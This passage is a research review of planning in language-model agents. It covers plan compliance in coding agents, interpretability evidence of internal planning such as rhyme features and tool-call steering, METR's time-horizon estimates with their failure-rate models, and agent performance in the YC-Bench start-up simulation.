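| Patch moved before reproduction | Moderate drop | Moderate drop | 38.3% to 38.0% | Not stated |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |

DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence about planning. With the reproduction step removed from the plan, the model wrote its commands as plain text that the scaffold could not run on 349 of the 500 bugs. When the plan asked for a final summary, the model did this on 413. Most of those runs ended after repeated errors. Asking for a final summary should not affect how an agent repairs code, so the change of prompt probably disrupted the model's use of the scaffold.

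With no plan, the agent received only the bug report and an instruction to make the required changes. Most of Devstral-small's trajectories still went through the four phases in the standard order. GPT-5 mini followed part of that order, often skipping reproduction. Habit therefore accounts for much of these two models' compliance and explains why their performance fell so little without the plan. The two DeepSeek models mostly just read and edited code. They had only partly followed the plan when given one, but they did much worse without it. A plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't follow it closely, perhaps because it reminds the agent of the later checks and makes it less likely to submit too early.

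The four models together made 96 repairs that succeeded only without the standard plan. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan three times and found that many outcomes changed between identical runs. Only 31 of the 96 repairs remained after they excluded the unstable bugs. In the cases they read, the model following the standard plan wrote a faulty reproduction test, then spent its effort on patches that could never pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. These cases seem to favor flexibility, though Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have remembered the published repair from its training data.

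Adding phases to the plan helped none of the models. One version told the agent to run the project's existing tests before navigation and again after validation. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran these tests, so the instruction changed little. DeepSeek-V3 carried out only a little over half of the planned phases and fixed fewer bugs. Running every existing test at the start fills the context with long output, and Liu and colleagues think this drew the model towards setting up the test environment and away from finding the fault. Adding a final summary did no comparable harm to DeepSeek-V3, because the repair was finished by then.

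The reordered plan put patching the code before writing the reproduction test. Devstral-small's compliance scores show that it mostly ignored the change. On the bugs it fixed, it scored 0.99 for phases present but 0.75 for order kept, which is exactly the score an agent gets for going through all four phases in the old order. Writing the test first is usually better, because the test confirms what the fault is before the agent edits the code. An agent that overrides a poor instruction in this way makes a sensible decision but gets a lower compliance score.

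### Why an incomplete plan can do more harm than none

The success rates of GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fell little without a plan, but fell clearly with a plan that omitted reproducing the bug, even though all the advice in that plan was sound. In the recorded trajectories, both models reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with the incomplete one. This suggests that a model without a plan falls back on the procedure it learned in training, which includes reproduction. When given a plan that goes from navigation to patch, the model may treat it as complete and partly suppress the steps it leaves out.

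A missing phase hurts performance most when the model depends on it. GPT-5 mini did much worse without validation, which it uses to catch its own wrong patches and try again. DeepSeek-V3, which seldom validated its work unprompted, did only slightly worse. Devstral-small did worse without reproduction than without validation. Liu and colleagues treat its ability to write correct patches without checking them as another possible sign that it had seen the bugs before.

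The paper claims that agents do worse with a bad plan than with no plan. Some of the largest losses behind that claim come from DeepSeek-R1, and its malformed commands account for many of them. The results for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small are better evidence, but they support a narrower claim that a model with a good procedure of its own can perform worse when given a plan that omits an important part of that procedure. Someone writing instructions for such a model does better to leave the procedure out than to include only part of it.

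### Repeating the plan

If agents lose track of the plan in a long history, repeating the plan should help. Liu and colleagues reinserted the standard plan into the context every five steps, and all four models succeeded more often. They report that the reminders kept agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated directories. The improvement remained when they considered only bugs with stable outcomes.

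The gain did not come mainly from higher compliance. DeepSeek-V3's average compliance rose from 0.83 to 0.85 on the bugs it fixed and from 0.81 to 0.83 on the others. The averages for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small hardly changed, and in DeepSeek-R1's failed runs compliance fell from 0.72 to 0.42. A reminder may help in ways that the sequence of phases does not show. For example, an agent that returns from an irrelevant directory to the faulty file is still in the navigation phase, so its score stays the same although its work has improved. Any regular prompt to get on with the repair might also have been just as effective. Inserting a neutral message of the same length every five steps would test this.

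This experiment comes closest of any in the paper to testing whether compliance causes success, because the model, the bugs and the content of the plan stay the same. It gives good evidence that repeating a plan helps these agents, but little evidence that following its phases more exactly helps. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a warning signal during a run and advise against training agents to maximise it.

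### Harder bugs and other agents

The models fixed so few of the 266 Python bugs in SWE-bench Pro that Liu and colleagues kept only the 31 that at least one model could fix with the standard plan. On these, compliance was 13% lower on average than on SWE-bench Verified. Agents gave up early on writing reproduction tests. Many, especially those using the DeepSeek models, alternated between reading and editing without ever validating a patch.

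Two explanations fit the drop, and the study's results are consistent with both. One is that the bugs are harder, so a four-word outline helps less. The other is that they are less likely to appear in training data, so a memorised routine may no longer fit. Choosing the 31 bugs by success under the standard plan also favours that plan over the other seven, because some of those successes will have been due to luck.

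*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found a similar difference between the two sets using a broader measure, "behavioral drift", which includes breaking the plan and switching back and forth between the same actions or thoughts. Drift occurred in 86% of ordinary trajectories on SWE-bench Pro and 78% on SWE-bench Verified. The paper also describes LivePlan, a system in which an adviser intervenes while the agent works. Many of the riskier kinds of drift disappeared from LivePlan's final trajectories. Some plan violations remained in runs that fixed the bug, and the paper considers that unplanned behaviour productive.

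The four models Liu and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and two of them fixed fewer than 40% of the bugs. Every run used SWE-agent, and another scaffold might place the plan elsewhere or cut the history differently. Newer models may follow instructions more closely, which would make reminders less useful and bad plans more harmful. The metric would also work for other kinds of tasks if someone defined suitable phases. Liu and colleagues give the example of a research agent whose phases are observing, reading, forming a hypothesis, experimenting and analysing.

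### With and without the plan in context

The reminder experiment raises the question of how a model internally uses a plan after the agent has moved on to later steps. A language model computes its internal state afresh from the text in its context, so it could keep using the plan's text at every step. It could also stop using that text quite early, because the agent's later actions and their results already reflect the plan.

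Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Don't Persist*, compared the model's internal state with and without the plan. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, on 80 household tasks in ALFWorld. Near the start of each task, a message asked the agent to state its complete plan, and the agent then worked as usual. Afterwards they replayed the same actions and results to the model with the message and the plan deleted. At each step they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents its processing just before it answers, from both histories. They measured the difference as

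1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

where h_A is the hidden state with the plan in context and h_B the state without it. The value is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Before the plan, the two histories are identical, so the difference was practically zero. It was 0.453 at the first action after the plan, 0.110 at the second, and about 0.027 by the fifth. The decline was almost the same for tasks with short plans and those with long ones. In a smaller version of the model, the difference fell from 0.382 at the first action to 0.068 at the second.

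Mehta and Datta first read this as evidence that an agent does not carry its plan forward internally and depends on the text staying in context. An earlier paper, *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025), similarly argues that models fail to retain information they have not written down. But the replay doesn't test whether the model forgot anything, because the second history never included the plan. A test of retention would start with the plan in both histories and later remove it from one. Mehta and Datta say this test is needed before anyone uses their method to decide what to delete.

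The small later differences do not fit well with an agent that relies on rereading its plan either. If the text still strongly guided each action, deleting it should keep making a large difference. A simpler possibility is that the model infers much of the plan from the actions the plan has already produced, which remain in the replayed history. If the agent has picked up an egg and carried it to the fridge, the next step is fairly clear even without the list.

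Part of the first jump may be unrelated to the plan's content, because the two histories also differ in length and in how the conversation runs. Mehta and Datta did not compare the plan with irrelevant text of the same length. They originally reported an even steeper drop on HotpotQA questions, but later excluded that result because their software had put the plan back into the history that was meant to omit it. Reasoning models are also harder to test this way because they may restate the plan while they think, which leaves copies behind when the original is deleted.

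A separate experiment measured success directly. The agent attempted 30 ALFWorld tasks five times each under four rules for what stayed in its context. Three of the rules shortened the history but kept the system prompt and the four latest messages.

| What the agent could see | Successful runs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Full history | 85 (56.7%) |
| Shortened history | 33 (22.0%) |
| Shortened history, with the plan kept | 31 (20.7%) |
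| Shortened history, with plan reminders when a detector called for them | 37 (24.7%) |

Shortening the history cut success by more than half, and keeping the plan recovered none of the loss. The agent must have needed something else from the deleted text, perhaps a record of which cupboards it had already searched or what it was carrying. Mehta and Datta conclude that a scaffold should preserve the goal, recent observations, important tool results and unfinished subgoals as well as the plan. With only 30 tasks, the differences between the three shortened versions are too small to mean much.

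Repeating the plan didn't help their agents in another test either. On 30 tasks with long step limits, agents with no reminders, reminders triggered by a detector, or constant reminders differed by at most one in the number of tasks they solved. Reminders did help Liu and colleagues' coding agents, but those reminders restated a sound procedure written by people. The ALFWorld agents were reminded of their own plans, which they had written before seeing most of the house, and repeating a plan doesn't correct any errors in it.

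### Outdated and mistaken guidance

The plans Liu and colleagues tested were incomplete or awkwardly ordered, but none contained false information. In ordinary use, guidance can be wrong. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIRAGE, a benchmark for how well agents cope with imperfect guidance, such as outdated or mistaken instructions.

A compliance score alone is misleading when the plan is faulty, because an agent scores lower for leaving it. But an agent that readily leaves faulty plans may also leave correct ones and skip a check it needed. To judge an agent, an evaluator therefore has to know whether the plan was correct and whether the agent had seen any evidence against it when it left.

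## Signs of planning inside language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but most of the computation behind a token never appears in the text. For each token in its context, the model computes a hidden state at every layer. A mechanism called attention lets the computation for later tokens use the hidden states of earlier ones. The model can therefore work something out at one token and use it many tokens later.

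Training can encourage a language model to prepare for later tokens. When a model mispredicts the twentieth token, training also adjusts the computation at the fifth token if the hidden states there contributed to the error. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) uses the term "pre-caching" for computing something that does not help with the current prediction but will help later.

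Wu and colleagues showed that pre-caching occurs in an artificial task with numbers. At random moments, a small network had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results, which is hard to do all at once. With ordinary training, its error was below 0.1, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. When the researchers blocked the training signal from reaching earlier positions, the error stayed at 0.97 or more. The ordinary network had learned to compute the function for each number as it arrived and store the result.

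### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers can look for planning in a language model by training a probe, usually a simple formula, to predict the model's later output from an earlier hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the state contains information about what the model will write.

The other way is to change the hidden state and see whether the later output changes as expected. In patching, researchers copy in a hidden state from a different run. In steering, they add a signal that stands for a particular word, rhyme or decision.

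Intervention gives stronger evidence than probing because a model can contain information it never uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later numbers, even though the model doesn't need to plan. They therefore set two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word.

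They tested this on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to take into account the word that follows. Before the article, Qwen-3 models had active features (internal signals that each respond to one concept) for accounting. Switching such features off made "an" less likely when the models had chosen it correctly, and raising them to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely when the models had failed. Only the largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" without such changes. This is planning in both senses, but it reaches only two words ahead.

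### Grammar and path-finding

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, read hidden states without a probe, because a probe can learn to solve part of the task itself. They compressed the hidden states from the start of a text into a code A, and the final hidden state at a later token into a code B. They then calculated the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

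I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

The sum covers every pair of codes, and p(a, b) is how often the pair occurs. The result is zero if the codes are independent. If each code has two equally likely values and one code determines the other, the result is one bit. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each result by the largest in the same experiment, so their figures show how the signal changes along the output but can't be used to rank tasks by how much planning they involve.

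The researchers trained small models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on each task. In the grammar task, a model continued sentences from an artificial language. The signal was strongest for the first new token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. In the path-finding task, the prompt listed the links of a random network, and the model wrote a route of four or six nodes from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The signal stayed high along the route. On short routes, the early states shared more information with the second of the two middle nodes than with the first, which would fit a model that works backwards from the goal.

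Part of the difference comes from the tasks. A grammar allows many continuations, so the start of a sentence can't determine the tenth token, while a path-finding prompt contains everything needed to find the route. Hidden states that only encoded the prompt could therefore share information with later steps, even if the model found the route one node at a time. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

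A further experiment partly avoids this problem. Each network had two correct routes and one decoy. When the model wrote one correct route, the researchers compared how much information its early states contained about the other correct route and about the decoy. The prompt contained both, so encoding the prompt should not favour either. The table shows the information about the unused correct route divided by the information about the decoy.

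| Training method | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: accuracy | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models had begun to distinguish correct routes from the decoy before they wrote anything. The effect was much weaker on long routes. The researchers did not change any hidden states, so the results don't show whether the models compared the two correct routes before choosing or left the information about the second one unused.

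### The rhyming experiment

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues read and changed the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers approximated the model's internal activity with 30 million features, and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance, rather than looking for one only when it reached the end of the line.

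Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model switch to "habit" and replace the comparison "like a" in the middle of the line with wording that suited "habit". When the researchers injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model ended the line with "green". In this couplet, the intervention affected the last word only when they applied it at the line break.

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

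Suppression is better evidence of planning than injection, because it removes something the model had activated on its own. A strong injected signal might make the model write a word it would never have planned. The 70% figure therefore measures how often injection works, and Haiku may plan less often than that. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed planned words in the rest, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

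### Rhymes in other models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Haiku's hidden states, so they have run similar tests on open models. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states for two rhymes, then added it at the last word of the first line. This shifted the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in some that already rhymed poorly.

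To test whether steering had also changed the rest of the second line, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final rhyming word, then had the model fill in the last word without steering. The model chose the rhyme it had been steered toward about as often as it chose the original rhyme after a line written without steering. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and occurs even in models with 1 billion parameters.

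The last word of the first line is a weak place to test for planning, however, because that word sets the rhyme. Changing its hidden state is rather like changing the word in the prompt, so it would also affect a model that looked back for a rhyme only when the line had to end. The line break has no sound of its own, so any information it holds about the rhyme must come from the model's processing. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

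In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show how much the results of reading a model's hidden states can differ from the results of intervening on them. They ran models on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied hidden states from one run into the other and counted how often the second line rhymed with the first line of the run the states came from.

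| Model | States copied at the last word | States copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all four models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information there. In the others, the line break probably picks up the information from the word just before it, and later computation doesn't use that copy. The figures come from only five pairs of lines. When Ma and Rui copied a single layer in Gemma-3-27B, the best average was 63%, and results for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

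Small models show little sign of planning at the line break. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B improvises on the same poem task for which Haiku plans, and switches between planning and improvising on programming tasks. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, replaced Gemma-2-2B's whole hidden state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could be due to chance. In another test, steering the model towards a word at the line break made it write that word first in 703 of 720 lines. Jacopin treats these results as limiting where Anthropic's finding applies, not as refuting it.

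Size alone can't explain where planning appears, because Gemma2 9B responded to steering at the line break, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B didn't respond to copied states there. The models may rhyme in different ways. Hanna and Ameisen traced one way in Qwen-3 14B, which writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that represent an approaching line break become active, and the model retrieves the rhyme from the first line.

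When Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 14B at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. This seems to conflict with the deletion test of Maar and colleagues. The reason may be that Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while they compared the two sets of words, which could hide a small contribution from the words themselves. They found some features that prepared for short phrases such as "in the night", but conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14B model.

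### Useful now or prepared for later

Wu and colleagues describe a rival explanation, which they call breadcrumbs, for why a probe can predict later text. The features that help most with predicting the next token may also help with later tokens. In a cake recipe, for instance, a feature for cake helps to predict the next word and many words after it. A probe could then predict later text even if the model had not prepared for it specifically.

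They tested this on ordinary language by again blocking the training signal from reaching earlier tokens. Small models, about the size of GPT-2, lost little performance, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The drop in performance grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Ma and Rui also found little long-range preparation in general text, where their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

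The interventions rule out one version of the rival explanation, in which the information is an unused by-product, but they leave the breadcrumbs explanation open because later computation can use a feature that the model computed to predict the next token. The "accountant" feature helps the model choose "an" immediately and "accountant" one word later, so it fits the breadcrumbs explanation, but it also counts as backward planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

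The rhyming result is harder to explain this way, because the next word after the line break is "His", and a feature for "rabbit" seems to help little in predicting it. A direct test would be to suppress the "rabbit" feature and measure whether the model gets worse at choosing the line's first word.

### From words to tool calls

The experiments closest to agents concern a single decision, whether to call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They trained a probe on the hidden state just before the model began its written reasoning. Given one case where the model later called a tool and one where it did not, the probe distinguished them correctly more than 90% of the time.

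At the strongest setting, steering changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction of the change. Steering with a signal from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play the song, but with steering it reasoned that the volume tool must be the right one and set the volume to 100. A model's written reasoning can evidently justify a choice that the reasoning did not produce.

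The researchers kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so these results don't show that the early hidden state alone determines the decision. The probe may also have detected how well the request matched the available tools, since the prompt contains both. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that steering also changed tool decisions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

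*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) used probes at the end of each sentence to predict how likely a reasoning model was to show a certain behaviour later. It then used these predictions to control the model's output by sampling several candidates for each sentence. The predictions are therefore useful, but this isn't evidence that the model itself relies on them.

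These tests cover a few tokens, a line of verse, a route of at most six nodes or one decision about a tool, so none of them shows that a model plans internally over hours of tool use. An agent that repairs software for hours may make hundreds of tool calls, and many of its choices depend on results that did not exist when it started.

To test for planning on that scale, researchers would have to find an unwritten subgoal in the agent's hidden states, change it, and see whether tool calls made much later also change. They would also have to distinguish internal planning from the agent's use of its context, where a written plan or earlier actions may already indicate what to do next.

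## Success on long tasks and in year-long simulations

Researchers study longer work by measuring whether an agent can finish tasks that take people hours, or by having it run a business in a year-long simulation. Such work takes memory, knowledge and accurate execution as well as planning, so a failure alone isn't enough to tell which of these was missing.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

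*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the others, it uses experts' estimates or the times recorded when people tested the task for quality. It then places a model in a scaffold, such as ReAct, runs it six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

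P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published these estimates for its current set of 228 tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
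| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The measured horizon also depends on which tasks are used. GPT-5's was 138 minutes on the earlier set of 170 tasks and 214 minutes on the current set.

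A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, and an agent with that horizon doesn't necessarily plan five hours ahead. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Nobody could list all the repairs in advance, so an agent might do well by choosing one step at a time and remembering what it had tried. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

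### The constant-failure-rate model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent runs the same small risk of making a fatal mistake for every minute of work that a task would take a person. This would explain why an agent that can do eight hours of work can't do sixteen by working for eight hours twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

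Let h be the failure rate per minute. The chance of completing a task of t minutes is then

S(t) = e^(−ht)

To find the horizon T_p for a success rate p, set S(T_p) = p, which gives T_p = −ln(p)/h. The unknown rate h cancels when one horizon is divided by another:

T₈₀/T₅₀ = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322

An agent should therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and 99% of the time on tasks about 1/69 as long.

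Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close to this prediction. Its 50% horizon in METR's original paper was 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Claude Opus 4.5 fell well short. Its 50% horizon on the original set of tasks was 289 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

### Why the 80% horizon was so short

Some of the gap may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, its 80% horizon would be between 35 and 408 minutes. The measured 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls just below that range, but it is also uncertain.

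The curve fitting may also contribute, because METR reads both horizons off a single curve. For Opus 4.5, the two values imply a slope (β) of about 0.58, compared with about 1.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On this flatter curve, Opus 4.5 has a 91% chance of succeeding at a five-minute task and a 43% chance at an eight-hour one. A few unexpected failures on short tasks or successes on long ones could flatten a curve this way, as could wrong estimates of how long the tasks take people.

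Differences between tasks could produce the whole gap even if the failure rate never changed within a task. Suppose 60% of the tasks at every length suit the agent and have a half-life of 1,100 minutes, meaning its chance of success halves with every 1,100 minutes of work. The other 40% suit it badly and have a half-life of 29 minutes. Its average success rate is then 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, which matches both METR values. Most of its failures on 27-minute tasks are on the badly suited ones. At 289 minutes, it fails nearly all of the badly suited tasks but still completes most of the others.

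METR's results for GPT-5 show that tasks of similar length do differ this much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore partly reflects how many of the tasks the model can do at all.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted the Weibull distribution, which lets the rate change during a task:

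S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the timescale and k sets how the failure rate changes over the task. The rate is constant if k = 1 and falls if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, while the value for people was about 0.37. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. This is much closer to 27 minutes than the original prediction was, though an exact match would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to the human value, and says he is puzzled that its estimate was similar to those of other models.

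A falling failure rate might mean that an agent that gets through the early steps has probably understood the task, like the plans in the earlier arithmetic that rested on a correct reading of a bug report. But a mixture of easier and harder tasks produces the same pattern, as Ord pointed out in his first paper. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know when the mistake that caused the failure occurred in each run, which success rates at different task lengths don't show.

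The choice of model matters most for very reliable work. For a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the Weibull model with k = 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull model, but Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as the Weibull model's. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, and very short ones. For tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, the Weibull model's falling failure rate gives a success rate of about 20%, compared with 6% under a constant rate.

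### Execution with the plan supplied

A model with a perfect plan can still fail if it executes the plan badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution alone by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed.

They began with the same compounding argument, counted in steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct an error, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a success rate s gives

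H = ln(s)/ln(p)

At a success rate of s = 0.5, a model that gets 99% of its steps right can complete a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it can complete one of about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of short questions, lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long.

In the experiment, the model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. These words served as the plan, so the model did not have to decide what to do next.

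The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being entirely correct by turn 15. Larger models stayed correct for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

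Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so some of the decline came from length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way also continues a pattern of mistakes.

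Three larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect even at turn 100 when their history was correct, but got worse as the researchers added mistakes to it. Telling models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. Removing the earlier history reduced it, though an agent in ordinary work may need that history.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to produce correct results rather than likely continuations.

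Sinha and colleagues tested GPT-5 and its competitors only on how many words they could add up in a single turn, where there are no earlier answers to copy. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Most leading models of 2026 also reason before they answer, so they may be free of self-conditioning too, but these experiments don't establish that. Reasoning also doesn't prevent every kind of repetition, since Otani and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash, a reasoning model, often repeated tool calls that had already failed.

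The rising error rate and the falling failure rate in METR's data need not conflict, because the two studies measure different things. Every step of the adding task is equally hard and any mistake is final, while METR's tasks vary in difficulty and let an agent notice and repair its errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* therefore shows that execution can fail even with a perfect plan, but not how often execution errors cause agents to fail at real work.

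### A simulated start-up

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested planning and execution together. A model runs a start-up for a simulated year, beginning with $200,000 and eight employees whom it can't replace. It accepts contracts from six clients, assigns employees and decides when to move time forward. It goes bankrupt if its funds fall below zero, and otherwise its score is the money it has at the end.

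Several rules make early choices matter later. Completing work for a client builds trust, which can eventually halve the work that client's contracts require, but it slightly weakens trust with the other clients. Each completed contract also raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it. About a third of the clients are "adversarial". After the model accepts one of their well-paid contracts, the simulation at least triples the work, making the deadline nearly impossible to meet. The model can identify these clients only from its record of failures.

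The model's context includes its 20 most recent turns and a scratchpad it can rewrite at any time. Anything it doesn't write in the scratchpad eventually disappears from its context.

He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. On average, two other models made a profit and seven lost money. Of the 36 runs, 14 ended in bankruptcy. GLM-5's runs cost about $8 each in model fees, compared with $86 for Opus 4.6.

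The best models concentrated on one or two clients early and benefited from their growing trust. Most of the others spread their work across clients, which resembles a myopic trap. Each contract may look attractive on its own, but the company never gets the lighter workload that trust would bring.

### Planning, memory and execution in YC-Bench

He and colleagues studied four models in detail.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | Main failures |
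|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | Accepted a contract from a client on its own blacklist, and missed deadlines on harder work |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | Repeated the same routine and accepted 12 adversarial contracts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | Wrote sound rules and then broke them |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | Noticed its problems but did not act on them |

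Gemini 3 Flash's main problem was planning. It repeatedly accepted a contract, assigned all eight employees, started the work and moved time forward. It rarely inspected a contract or changed its approach. All 12 of its adversarial contracts failed, but it still finished fifth of the 12 models. With this simple, rigid routine, it did better than Sonnet, which had a sensible strategy but didn't follow it.

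On turn 7 of one run, Sonnet wrote a correct formula for checking whether it could finish a contract by its deadline, and a rule to take one contract at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. The rules were in its scratchpad and the turn on which it wrote them was still in its context, so memory loss can't explain this. Of its 17 failed contracts, seven would have succeeded if it had assigned all eight employees, and another three failed because the employees were unsuited to the work.

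Sonnet also had problems with memory. Two of the 17 failures happened because it returned to adversarial clients whose pattern it had never recorded. Its notes also still showed a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

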